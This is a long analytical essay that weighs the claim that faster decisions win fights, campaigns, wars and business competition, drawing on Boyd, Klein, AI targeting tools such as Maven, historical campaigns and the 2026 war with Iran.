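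To find the condition for waiting, we can differentiate the formula. The probability of success changes at the rate

e^(-λt) × (q(k + λ)·e^(-kt) − λ)

The bracket shrinks as t grows, so the probability may rise and then fall, but it can't start rising again. Waiting pays only if the bracket is positive at t = 0, which means q(k + λ) > λ. Subtracting qλ from both sides gives

qk > λ(1 − q)

The left side is the rate at which thinking initially removes mistakes, and the right side is the rate at which delay makes otherwise correct decisions wrong. With q = 0.4 and k = 0.5, waiting helps if λ is below one third, which means roughly that the picture has at least an even chance of staying accurate for two minutes.

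AI can speed up a decision by doing the thinking faster or by hurrying an officer into acting sooner. If a machine does the same thinking ten times as fast, k rises from 0.5 to 5, and in the slow case the best time to act is after 55 seconds, with a 98 per cent chance of success. If an officer thinks no faster than before but the software hurries him into acting after 55 seconds, his chance is 73 per cent. The cycle time is the same in both cases, so an army that measures only cycle time can't tell whether AI has sped up the thinking or cut it short.

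### A rival who does not wait

If a rival acts at once, succeeds 60 per cent of the time and ends the contest by succeeding, the patient side gets its turn only when the rival fails. Its chance of success then falls from 88 to about 35 per cent (0.4 × 0.88). It would have had a 60 per cent chance if it had acted just before the rival, and 42 per cent even if both had acted at the same moment and luck had decided whose action took effect first.

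The speed claim holds in this contest, and real fights can be much like it, such as when two tanks meet at a crossroads or a missile closes on a ship. Speed is decisive because one success ends the contest. If the rival's success only gained it some ground, the patient side could still take its better-judged turn afterwards.

Even in a duel, if the rival's instant decisions succeed less than about 31 per cent of the time, the patient side does better to let him go first and then act at its own best moment.

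The model covers a single decision, so it cannot represent tempo. It assumes that more thought always reduces error, although people sometimes talk themselves into mistakes. Nobody knows λ, q or k for a real battle, and an opponent will try to change all three. The model also gives the decider no option of doing nothing. If a mistaken strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, he should strike only when his chance of being right is above 90 per cent. In the slow case his chance never gets that high, so he should hold fire however long he thinks.

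Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argued much of this without a model. He wrote that talk of outpacing the enemy's loop neglects the quality and timing of decisions, because a commander may gain more by acting at the moment of greatest relative advantage than by acting first. It also assumes that the enemy reasons as we do, from similar information. He also argued that acting quickly makes matters worse when someone has already corrupted what a force sees.

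Daniels is right that speed alone is a poor measure, and the slow case supports him. But he contrasts speed and quality too sharply, since a machine that thinks faster and equally well improves both. His argument is weakest in the duel, where a quick decision that is right 60 per cent of the time beats a slow one that is right 88 per cent of the time. He concedes that a consistent advantage in acting and reacting could be decisive.

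### Trained recognition

The psychologist Gary Klein's research is the best challenge to the idea that faster decisions are less accurate, because experts often seem to be both fast and right. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it to find the points where he could have chosen differently.

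The interviewers found 156 decision points. The commanders decided 78 per cent of them in under a minute, many in under 30 seconds. At more than 80 per cent of the points, they recognised the situation as typical of a kind they knew and did what usually worked, without considering anything else. They compared options at fewer than 12 per cent. Many commanders didn't feel they had made decisions at all, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest what a foolish novice might have done instead.

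Gary Klein and his colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. Its central claim, according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Klein's website, is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first.

In the model, an expert has a low q. Suppose his instant decisions are wrong 10 per cent of the time rather than 40. In the slow case, he succeeds 90 per cent of the time if he acts at once and 93 per cent if he waits the ideal two minutes. He gains only three points by waiting, compared with 28 for the less skilled decider, so he loses little by acting quickly.

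We can't tell from the study how low q was on the fire ground, because Klein and his colleagues looked at how commanders decided and didn't grade the decisions. They did notice errors of judgment in some incidents. The timings come from memory, and the researchers coded "immediately" as under a minute. The study is good evidence that experts decide by recognition, but weaker evidence that those decisions are usually right.

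Recognition also depended on the fire being familiar. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local commanders had fought. They decided more slowly there, comparing options at 8 of 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents, and eventually called in consultants.

An expert can also notice when a situation does not fit the usual pattern. In another incident, a commander led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was very hot but strangely quiet. He could not explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect were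 an unusual combination.

### From a loop to a line

Sam White, a strategist at the US Army War College, thinks armed forces are handing this kind of recognition to machines. In *Untying the OODA Loop* (2026), he argues that they are turning Boyd's loop, in three stages, into a straight line he calls "predict-act".

In White's first stage, observing and orienting merge into recognition. The F-35 fighter, for example, combines its radar, its cameras and data from other units into one picture on the pilot's visor. In the next stage, recognition turns into anticipation, as when software uses an enemy's past movements and supply routes to forecast where he will dig in. In the last stage, the system acts once its confidence in a forecast passes a threshold, and the only human decision is setting that threshold beforehand.

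White argues that a loop corrects itself through feedback, whereas a line runs straight from forecast to action, and the forecast may be accurate without any understanding of why. He thinks threats faster than human judgment are driving the change from loop to line, so he wants commanders to set the limits beforehand rather than try to stop it.

Boyd's 1995 diagram already allowed for skipping the explicit decision, which works as long as the orientation behind it fits the situation. White's best examples are systems for which this fit is easy to achieve. The Phalanx gun and the Iron Dome missile defence predict where a fast object will be a few seconds from now, which depends mostly on its speed and course. Predicting what a government intends by moving three divisions towards a border is a different kind of problem. For larger operations, White's evidence is mostly planning software that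 proposes courses of action and attaches confidence levels to them, but does not carry them out.

White also likens the new tools to Klein's model, saying that the armed forces have in effect automated the expert's recognition. A reader commenting on the article objected that this covers only part of what Klein described. Besides matching patterns, experts notice what is missing, imagine carrying out a plan to see where it would fail, and work out what is causing what. The reader considers the fused picture on the visor closer to better observation than to orientation.

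The burning house example supports the reader's objection, since a system that only matched patterns might have reported a fire at the back of the house and advised more water. But engineers could build a system that raises an alarm when the evidence stops fitting together, and White proposes filters of roughly this sort. The objection applies to how armies use pattern-matching software, and doesn't show that machines can't orient.

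White also warns about what happens when fast systems interact. On 6 May 2010, by his account, competing trading programs drove the American stock market into a "flash crash" that erased about a trillion dollars in minutes. He fears the same between nuclear-armed states, where a faulty sensor might lead one side's system to strike and the other's to retaliate before any leader knew there was a crisis. The model above can't represent this because it treats λ as a property of the world, while two fast systems make each other's pictures of the world outdated.

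### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that data and judgment about what is worth doing become more valuable when prediction gets cheaper, because they complement it, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. This is their answer to those who expect machines to take over the whole cycle. In a later article, "Prediction and Judgment" (*International Security*, 2022), they conclude that reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

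In their account, whether a machine can act alone depends on how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgment is. Supply and administration have plenty of data and settled goals, so armies can automate much of both. The civilian model is the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks follow well-mapped routes with predictable traffic, as Georgia Tech explained in a 2022 news item on the research. Strategy and command have little reliable data and contested goals, so they remain work for people. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require hard judgments, so people and machines should share the work.

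Goldfarb and Lindsay put targeting in the remaining category, where the goal is clear but the data are poor, and call it an automation risk. A commander can easily write the goal down, which makes automation tempting, but the machine then pursues that goal on weak evidence. In the model's terms, q is high, and a faster system reaches the wrong vehicle sooner. The launcher by the grain store is an example.

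*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, which formally models a choice between a safe action and a risky one, finds that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. Goldfarb and Lindsay think judgment is hardest in war, so better forecasts may not make it more valuable there. People would still have to judge, but the falling price of prediction does not by itself show that they must become more important.

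Johnson doubts that armies can keep prediction and judgment apart in practice. He describes work by NATO and Johns Hopkins University on a digital assistant that would help decide which of the wounded to treat first. The assistant would have to predict each patient's chance of survival, but whether to treat a lightly wounded soldier before a badly wounded civilian is a judgment. A medic who receives a single ranked list gets both at once, and she is more likely to accept it unchanged under stress and time pressure.

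Johnson goes further, arguing that AI can't effectively or reliably complement human commanders in understanding a strategic situation, let alone replace them. His main reason is that machine predictions get worse where data are sparse. No two countries have exchanged nuclear strikes, so a system that advised on a nuclear crisis would have to learn largely from simulations, which contain their designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave.

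That is a serious problem, but human advisers have no experience of a nuclear exchange either. Johnson replies that people can reason their way to the best explanation of something new, and that their experience, emotion and luck give them a "sporting chance". He does not compare their record with a machine's. The pumping station example suggests a more modest conclusion, that sparse experience is a reason for both people and programs to slow down.

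### Deceiving a fast decider

The errors so far have been accidents, but an enemy will try to cause them, and he can exploit the fixed rules of a fast decider. Suppose a battery holds 40 interceptors and automatically fires one at anything that looks enough like a cruise missile. An enemy who learns what counts as enough can send 40 cheap decoys followed by one real missile. The battery would respond quickly to every decoy and have no interceptors left for the missile.

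An enemy can also corrupt the data from which a system learns, or change his behaviour so that what the system has learned is out of date. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect both, and they think enemies will also target human judgment by spreading disinformation and sowing division among allies. White warns that false signals could provoke a system into pre-emptive actions that the enemy has foreseen and wants.

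Deception can reverse the result of the duel. If the patient side uses a feint to cut the rival's instant success rate from 60 to 30 per cent, it can wait for its best moment and win about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more than it would by rushing to act first. Paul beat Marta this way in the fencing match, by exploiting her fast block.

Deciding slowly is also risky. If the battery's crew takes two minutes to sort decoys from missiles, the real missile may arrive in the meantime, and the attacker may be counting on that. Extra time helps only if it brings evidence that the deceiver doesn't control. A radar operator who stares longer at the same false echo learns nothing, so k is zero. The condition for waiting then fails, and he might as well act at once. If he can check a second radar at another site, k is positive.

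A false picture can also stop people from acting. According to Slightly East of New, tempo was only part of the reason the Japanese collapsed when the Soviet Union attacked them in Manchuria in 1945. The gap between what they believed and what was happening paralysed their decision-making.

White's remedies include circuit breakers that alert commanders to deception, and automatic responses that default to restraint when the system is uncertain. These would help against an accidental error or a clumsy trick. But Junaid Islam, in a 2019 article quoted on the website OODA Loop, argued that on a battlefield an enemy could shut down a system with such a switch just by feeding it confusing data. He proposed letting a person override the system instead, though that person would need time and independent evidence to know when to do so.

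White also proposes that commanders adjust the confidence threshold, raising it to near certainty in an ambiguous crisis and lowering it when missiles are on the way. This follows the model's logic of accepting more errors when delay does more harm. But a threshold prevents errors only when the system's confidence is low. The reader who criticised White noted that a confidence score depends on past training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy. If a decoy looks exactly like a missile, the system will wrongly identify it as one with 99 per cent confidence.

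### When success hides an outdated picture

A picture of the situation can also go out of date over months, while each decision based on it still looks sound. Small Wars Journal's *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026), by the psychologist Brandt Smith, describes a unit that uses AI to find targets. Its first strikes succeed, so people trust the system more and question it less. Then the enemy changes his habits and the strikes stop producing results. The analysts adjust thresholds and collect more data, but they ask too late whether the pattern they are tracking still means what it did.

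Smith argues that a faster cycle makes this worse, because the unit acts on the outdated picture more often before anyone reexamines it. The model's λ does not capture this kind of ageing. An officer can spend five careful minutes on each target and still get it wrong if he is checking the target against a pattern the enemy has abandoned.

Smith illustrates his argument with a small simulation, in which agents learn a strategy that works and keep using it for a while after the environment changes. He presents it only as an illustration, and because he built the agents to adapt this way, it is not evidence of how often real units get stuck. Units can also make the opposite mistake of changing their assumptions too readily. Success is usually a sign that a unit understands its situation correctly, so a unit that discarded its assumptions after every good week would waste effort and might abandon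 a method that still worked.

Smith's remedy is to make people responsible for the unit's picture of the situation. When results are good and confidence is rising, the unit should state its current assumptions, set out at least one rival explanation, and look for evidence that contradicts the success before it gives the system more speed or freedom. Smith thinks this is the main reason to keep a human in the loop, more than checking individual outputs.

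The weak point is that his failing unit already had analysts in the loop, who confirmed the patterns the system found and grew confident along with everyone else. A reviewer who sees only what the system shows him has the same reason to relax once it has been right for months.

A second team could judge a random tenth of the cases each week without seeing the system's conclusions. If the team and the system began to disagree more often, the commander would have a warning that the system's picture was becoming outdated, and the check would not delay any strikes. This is not human review in the strict sense, and it would catch an outdated pattern only after some wrong strikes had already happened.

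## Tempo in ground war and whole campaigns

An air duel depends on two people's decisions and usually ends within minutes, but an army may need a week to carry out what its general decided in an afternoon. Boyd began studying armies while learning how aircraft could destroy tanks. According to Hammond, he read military history in the Pentagon library, guided by a friend, the analyst Pierre Sprey. He came to think that winning armies, much like the Sabre, could change direction before their opponents could follow.

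### From two pilots to an army

Decision cycles run much faster at some levels of an army than at others. A platoon leader under fire may go from seeing to acting in a minute, while the corps above him needs two days to turn towards a new threat. Quick decisions at one level can also cause problems at another. If three company commanders each rush through a different gap in the enemy's line, the division may have no reserve left to send after any of them.

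Marching takes up most of the cycle at the higher levels, so faster decisions shorten it less than one might expect. Suppose a commander takes 4 hours to decide where to send his reserve, and the reserve takes 20 hours to get there. If his staff cut the deciding to 1 hour, the cycle falls from 24 hours to 21. He decides four times as fast and gains an eighth. In general, if deciding takes up a share d of the cycle and becomes s times faster, the new cycle, as a fraction of the old one, is

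1 − d + d/s

Here d, the share of the cycle spent deciding, is one sixth, so even instant decisions would shorten the cycle by only a sixth. In a fencing bout, where the blade needs only a fraction of a second to move, deciding takes up a much larger share of the cycle.

Supply also slows a fast army. Suppose a fleet of trucks brings 3,000 tonnes a day to an army 100 kilometres beyond its last railway station. At 300 kilometres, each round trip takes three times as long, so the same trucks bring only 1,000 tonnes a day. The general can then feed and fuel only a third as many divisions, however quickly he decides.

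The enemy can make this problem worse by retreating. He gives up land, but he gains time to raise new divisions while the attacker's trucks drive farther every day. A fighter pilot can break off a duel, but he can't raise new forces while he retreats.

People who say that tempo wins may mean that it wins engagements, campaigns or wars. An engagement is a single fight, and a campaign is a series of them aimed at one objective, such as taking a capital. A war ends only when one side accepts terms or can no longer fight. Boyd's followers knew the difference, and Hammond writes that the enemy "always has a vote" on when the conflict is over.

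### Manoeuvre warfare

In manoeuvre warfare, the doctrine that grew out of Boyd's reading, an army tries to strike an enemy force's weak points faster than the enemy can adjust, making much of the force useless without having to destroy it.

Boyd thought the Germans had found the best way to act quickly at every level. They used mission orders (*Auftragstaktik*), in which a commander explains what he wants to achieve and leaves the method to his subordinates. If a captain finds an undefended bridge and his request to cross must pass through battalion, brigade and division, each taking half an hour, he waits 90 minutes while the enemy sends engineers to blow up the bridge. Under mission orders, he already knows that the division wants to be over the river by nightfall, so he crosses without asking. This works only if he has trained long enough to judge the situation as his commander would.

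The US Marine Corps took up these ideas more fully than any other service. Hammond gives Boyd much of the credit, along with General Al Gray and Colonel Mike Wyly, and says that for five years Boyd taught manoeuvre warfare to every Marine officer who went through the Basic Course at Quantico, Virginia. In 1989, when Gray was Commandant, the Corps set out the doctrine in a short manual, *Warfighting*. It teaches a qualified version of the speed claim, that whoever makes and carries out decisions consistently faster gains a great and often decisive advantage.

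### France in 1940 and the generals' memoirs

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was the model for much of this. On 10 May the Germans attacked the Low Countries, and the best French and British forces moved north into Belgium to meet what their commanders thought was the main attack. The main attack came farther south, through the Ardennes forest, and German troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May. The French had planned a counter-attack with tanks there, but it began only the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing the river. German armoured columns reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

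The German invasion of France in 1940 is the strongest case for tempo in land war, because the Germans kept creating new emergencies before the French could move reserves to meet the last one. But a German feint had already led Allied commanders to send their best forces the wrong way. With a strong reserve behind Sedan, the French might have trapped the same fast columns. We can't tell from this campaign how much of the German victory came from tempo and how much from the misplaced Allied forces.

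In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Robinson argues that Boyd learned about such campaigns from people who had reasons to mislead him. Generals such as Heinz Guderian, Erich von Manstein and Friedrich von Mellenthin had written self-serving memoirs. The British theorist Basil Liddell Hart, who tried to claim credit for the German methods, had privileged access to captured generals and turned their testimony into a well-known book. Boyd "eagerly consumed" Liddell Hart's work, according to The Past's review of Robinson's book.

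Boyd had a chance to check the story in 1979 and 1980, when he and his fellow reformers questioned Mellenthin and another former general, Hermann Balck, at conferences. The generals contradicted many of the reformers' assumptions about mission orders, blitzkrieg and manoeuvre. Robinson complains that Boyd ignored this testimony and left his theory as it was. Professional historians were also unhappy with "Patterns of Conflict". Jay Luvaas, who taught history at West Point, wrote a critique in March 1981 that Spiller cites in his own.

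The fullest defence is Brown's review essay *Opportunity Lost* (2021). Brown is a Marine officer who has written a history of Boyd's influence on the Corps. Brown objects that Robinson judged Boyd's talk by a 1978 recording, made before the conferences, although the archives hold 33 slide versions of "Patterns of Conflict", several of them later, and 44 versions of Boyd's other briefings from after 1980. In a recording from about 1986, Boyd calls Liddell Hart's book "a lot of garbage". In one from 1989, he mentions Liddell Hart only 6 times, compared with 37 for Sun Tzu and 46 for Clausewitz.

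Brown shows that Boyd did not trust Liddell Hart blindly, at least by the mid-1980s. His defence of Boyd is weaker on the German generals. He shows that Boyd kept revising, but quotes no passage in which Boyd corrected his account of how the Germans fought. In 1989 Boyd was still using an interview with Field Marshal von Rundstedt from a book by Liddell Hart, and called the interview one of the few good things in the book. Rob Ehlers, a retired Air Force intelligence officer and historian, thinks Robinson goes much too far, but agrees in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist* that Boyd refused to modify many of his views when new evidence appeared. Robinson doesn't prove the charge of deliberate deceit, however.

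Robinson argues that German commanders used speed to surround enemy armies and then destroy them in big battles, a tradition that goes back to the Prussia of Frederick the Great. Boyd instead stressed the panic and paralysis that fast movement causes. Ehlers replies that nearly all of Boyd's examples end in a major battle anyway, but he concedes that disrupting enemy headquarters and supplies was usually a bonus of fast movement rather than its purpose. If so, speed got the Germans into position and firepower destroyed the enemy, which makes tempo one necessary part of the victory in France.

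### The Gulf War of 1991

In early 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The war lasted 43 days, and the ground attack took only the last four. Commanders and news anchors credited the coalition with getting inside the enemy's decision cycle, which pleased Boyd, as Hammond recalls.

Critics and defenders still dispute whether this was manoeuvre warfare. Robinson says it followed AirLand Battle, the US Army's doctrine of the time, which combined manoeuvre with destruction and synchronisation (units timing their actions to fit one another). Boyd had worried about synchronisation because it makes the quickest units wait for the slowest. Ehlers answers that Robinson forgets the air campaign, in which aircraft spent weeks avoiding Iraqi strengths and attacking weak points. He also says that both the air and ground attacks were highly destructive, and that the better Iraqi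 divisions could still fight when the bombing ended. Calling the campaign manoeuvre warfare therefore doesn't explain what defeated the Iraqis.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) rejects both the usual explanation for the coalition's victory over Iraq in 1991, that its technology won, and the main rival explanation, that the Iraqis were weak, demoralised or outnumbered. He argues that the difference in skill between the two sides let the technology do its damage. Modern sights and guns destroy a tank much more easily if its crew has left it in the open than if they have hidden it properly. He tested this with simulations of the battle of 73 Easting, a tank fight in the Iraqi desert, changing the skill and equipment of each side. The results fitted his theory, though a simulation can only apply the rules its designers give it.

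If Biddle is right, tempo explains little about the outcome of the 1991 Gulf War, because a slower coalition that shot as well could have won with nearly as few losses.

### Iraq in 2003

The case for speed looked stronger twelve years later, when the forces invading Iraq took Baghdad in three weeks. General Franks often said "speed kills", and by June this had become the favoured explanation of the victory, as Arkin (2003) noted in the *Los Angeles Times*. He warned that this explanation would shape the next fight over the military budget.

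*How We Took Saddam and His Airport by Surprise* (RealClearHistory, 2025) is an officer's first-hand account of a fast advance on Baghdad's airport. His force attacked a river crossing, code-named Peach, under smoke, while engineers in boats removed the demolition charges. It held off a counter-attack by several Iraqi brigades overnight. After some 50 hours of fighting, it drove on towards the airport without stopping to regroup, so that the Iraqis could not organise a defence there. He concludes that momentum denied them "time, space, and will to resist".

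Biddle examined that conclusion for the whole invasion in a 2007 article, "Speed Kills?", based on 176 interviews with people from both sides. Supporters of the speed explanation argued that the rapid advance kept the Iraqis from defending their cities, wrecking their own oil wells and bridges, or fighting with any determination.

Biddle found that the Iraqis did get fighters into the cities. The Americans would obviously need Baghdad and the river bridges, and paramilitaries were waiting there. One American brigade killed an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 of them in two armoured raids into the capital. Parts of four Republican Guard divisions also moved across the American line of advance after the war began, with help from couriers, mobile phones and observers in civilian clothes. The oil wells and bridges survived mainly because the Iraqis made little effort to destroy them. A local officer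 could have blown up properly wired wells or bridges in seconds, faster than any army can advance.

Many Iraqi soldiers had given up before the Americans arrived. More than half of one mechanised brigade had deserted before 21 March, and 280 of 400 soldiers in a force near Najaf left before making contact. Some commanders had written surrender plans before the bombing started. Speed may even have stiffened resistance in one case. On 23 March a hurried American supply unit lost its way and drove into an ambush in Nasiriyah. This seems to have encouraged some Iraqi soldiers who had been planning to desert to stay and fight.

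These figures need careful interpretation. Of 520 men in one battalion, 90 deserted before the air war and another 280 before their commander surrendered. Only the first 90 certainly left for reasons other than the speed of the advance. Captured officers may also have told their American interviewers that they had never meant to fight.

Biddle attributes the low American losses in the invasion to American skill and technology combined with Iraqi incompetence. Iraqi troops were poor shots, dug in badly and charged American tanks in the open. The regime also kept its most capable units off the best defensive ground, which he traces to Saddam Hussein's bad relations with his own army. At a place the Americans called Objective Montgomery, an American troop of 7 tanks and 6 infantry fighting vehicles attacked a full-strength Iraqi battalion with 20 T-72 tanks and won, although the Iraqis had been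 in prepared positions for a day and had time to get ready.

Hosmer's RAND study *Why Was the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion So Weak?* (2007), which draws on interviews with former senior Iraqi officials, attributes the collapse to several causes, including Saddam's strategic mistakes and the coalition's speed, which surprised and demoralised the defenders. Biddle's findings are consistent with this, since he argues only that American strengths could not have produced a victory with so few losses if Iraq had not also been weak.

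There is fairly good evidence that tempo helps to win engagements. At Sedan and at the river crossing in Iraq, defenders were reacting to a situation that had already changed. The evidence that tempo decides engagements is poor, because a prepared force lost to a better one at Objective Montgomery, and nobody has compared fast and slow attacks by equally skilled troops against the same defence.

### What defenders of manoeuvre warfare reply

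Marines drew a different lesson from Iraq. The Marine Corps Association's *Implications from Operation Iraqi Freedom for the Marine Corps* states, "The major observation is that maneuver warfare worked." The Corps was judging its own doctrine, but the doctrine's defenders can make a serious argument. Manoeuvre warfare tells commanders to find and exploit weaknesses. An enemy whose soldiers are ready to go home is the ideal target, and a slow advance might have given Saddam's enforcers time to make them fight. On this view, Biddle has described the conditions in which the doctrine works best.

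That reply is sound advice for a commander, but it is weak evidence because, like the later defence of the Korean example, it could explain any result. Showing that tempo caused the collapse would require examples of units that were still willing to fight on the day the Americans appeared and gave up because the Americans came so fast.

Ehlers defends Boyd more modestly. He agrees with Robinson that Boyd was wrong to treat manoeuvre as the key to success in every future conflict, but thinks manoeuvre is still useful as one approach among several. He also objects to Robinson's blaming Boyd for what went wrong in Iraq after the invasion. He attributes Franks's success in the first three weeks partly to Boyd, and the later failure mainly to policymakers who expected a short war and a friendly population. This defence is fair to Boyd, but it limits the claim about faster decisions to campaigns.

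### When the slower side outlasts the faster

Even in whole campaigns, the German army's success depended on the enemy having no room to retreat. Ehlers points out that from 1939 it won in Poland, Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries, France, Yugoslavia and Greece, which is hard to reconcile with Robinson's claim that it performed poorly in campaigns. But all these countries were small enough for the army to overrun before it outran its supplies or the defenders recovered.

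The Soviet Union survived Germany's attack in June 1941, although German armoured forces moved faster than the Soviet command could respond and captured hundreds of thousands of soldiers in one encirclement after another. Soviet commanders often decided slowly and badly, and Stalin forbade retreats that might have saved whole armies. But the Soviet state kept raising new divisions and moved much of its arms industry east, out of German reach. The Germans had to bring their supplies over worsening roads and railways whose track they first had to convert. By December they were stuck outside Moscow, where a Soviet counter-offensive drove them back. Ehlers blames the German failure on overconfidence and on bad planning, intelligence and logistics. Quicker decisions at the front would not have fixed these problems.

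Tempo can win a campaign against an enemy who is badly placed, badly trained or short of room to retreat, and the campaigns of 1940 and 2003 are good evidence for that. A competent enemy with space behind him can survive being outpaced for months.

Winning a campaign may not end a war, because the loser may go on fighting in some other way. Metz, who has studied the Iraq conflict since 2003, writes that American leaders did not expect a long campaign against insurgents when they removed Saddam. An early essay for the Hoover Institution described rapid and decisive victories in Afghanistan and Iraq but far less success in winning the peace. By 1986, according to Ehlers, Boyd was telling audiences that insurgents would always try to fight long wars of attrition, and would probably succeed if the government ignored the population's real grievances.

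| Campaign | Faster side | Result of the campaign | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1940 | Germany | Armistice after six weeks | Germany surrendered in 1945 |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Germany | Advance stopped outside Moscow | Germany surrendered in 1945 |
| Kuwait, 1991 | US-led coalition | Iraq driven out after 43 days | Iraq accepted the ceasefire terms |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | United States and Afghan militias | Taliban government fell within months | Taliban retook power in 2021 |
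| Iraq, 2003 | US-led coalition | Baghdad fell within three weeks | Years of insurgency |

The fast campaign settled the conflict only in Kuwait, and its limited aim helps explain why. The coalition wanted territory, which an army can take and hold without the enemy's agreement. In Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States wanted stable, friendly governments, which depended on what millions of people chose to do for years afterwards.

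### Faster targeting in the war with Iran

The newest test of the claim that faster decisions win began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, told reporters that AI tools were helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). His remark is close to Boyd's idea of getting inside the opponent's loop.

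The main tool was the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains how it works. The software combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 the command responsible for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box round anything that looks like a target, and a person can check the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike the target by time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

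Officers used to do this across eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, says analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion that had employed more than 2,000. This is the best public measure of what Maven does, but it comes from exercises in which nobody was trying to deceive the software.

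American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but it names no earlier campaign as the baseline, so the claim is hard to check. Maven surely contributed, but the total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in range and how many targets planners had already picked. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system performed.

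The first day's pace didn't last. By the White House's count, the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Pigman reports a rate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. These figures measure output. They don't measure cycle time, since a building struck on the first day may have been on a list for months, or tempo, which depends on what Iran could do in response. They also don't show how many targets were the right ones, and one of the first day's strikes destroyed a girls' school in Minab.

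Iran's response did not depend on deciding faster. It fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the region's oil and gas must pass. The Americans responded by blockading Iranian ports. In June the two sides agreed to halt a renewed round of attacks, according to an American official cited in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. Neither this pause nor those before and after it led to a lasting agreement. In August, Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts since February that had stopped the fighting temporarily.

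By the autumn, Iran was negotiating for an end to the war on all fronts, the release of its frozen assets, and the lifting of oil sanctions and the American blockade. Its foreign minister also wanted fewer American troops in the region, according to The Korea Times' *Iran says in 'intensive' negotiations with US to avert war* (2026). Washington wanted the strait open and concessions on Iran's nuclear programme. In September it rejected a phased Iranian plan because the nuclear concessions would have come too late, according to *Iranul anunță că ar putea redeschide Strâmtoarea Ormuz în două zile* (Antena 3), a Romanian report relaying *The New York Times*.

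By mid-November neither government had got these things. Attackers had hit more than 35 ships around the strait in October, more than in any earlier month of the war, and Iranian leaders were openly considering leaving the treaty that bars them from building nuclear weapons. Israel's defence minister said the mission was "not complete", while the head of Iran's security council urged Washington to surrender to Iran's demands, according to Gulf News' *Iran urges US to meet Hormuz demands*. President Trump reported progress in the talks and called further strikes "quite unlikely". His party had just lost the midterm elections, partly because of the war.

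Faster targeting let the United States hit a very large number of sites with few staff, and it may have spared US forces and allies many Iranian missiles. It did not paralyse Iran's leadership, which lost its top leader on the first day and more than 2,000 command sites in the next five weeks but could still close a strait, keep fighting and bargain. The remaining disputes are about what Iran will agree to, and more strikes per day do not by themselves secure its agreement.

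The war is unfinished, and the damage may yet push Iran to accept terms it would have refused in February. For now, it belongs with Iraq and Afghanistan as a war that tempo has not won. The evidence that tempo wins wars is weak, and the Iranian case adds a reason for doubt because time can work against the faster side. Iran did not need to decide quickly to leave the strait closed while fuel prices rose for American voters.

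## Speed in business competition

Managers took up the claim that speed wins at about the same time as the Marines. In 1988, a year before the Marine Corps published *Warfighting*, the *Harvard Business Review* printed George Stalk's *Time: The Next Source of Competitive Advantage*. Stalk, a consultant at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), argued that the best Japanese manufacturers were beating American ones by doing everything faster, from designing a product to delivering it. He and Thomas Hout expanded the article into a book in 1990, and BCG's *What Is Time-Based Competition?* still presents the idea as a tenet of business strategy.

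### Cutting out the waiting

Stalk did not mention Boyd in the article. He started from a 1958 model by Jay Forrester of MIT, who had borrowed his method from the systems that aim ships' guns. The model covered a factory, its warehouse, a distributor and retailers. An order waited three weeks at the retailer, two at the distributor and eight at the factory and its warehouse. Including mailing time and delivery of the goods, the cycle took 19 weeks.

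Delays like these make managers overreact. Suppose a shop sells 100 bicycles a week and keeps four weeks' sales in stock. If sales rise to 110, the owner orders 110 to replace what she sold and another 40 to bring her stock up to 440. The distributor sees orders jump by half and also orders extra to build up its stock. In Forrester's model, retail demand rose by 10 per cent and then stayed level. The factory's managers raised production by 40 per cent, cut it by 30 per cent when they saw they had overshot, and took more than a year to stabilise it.

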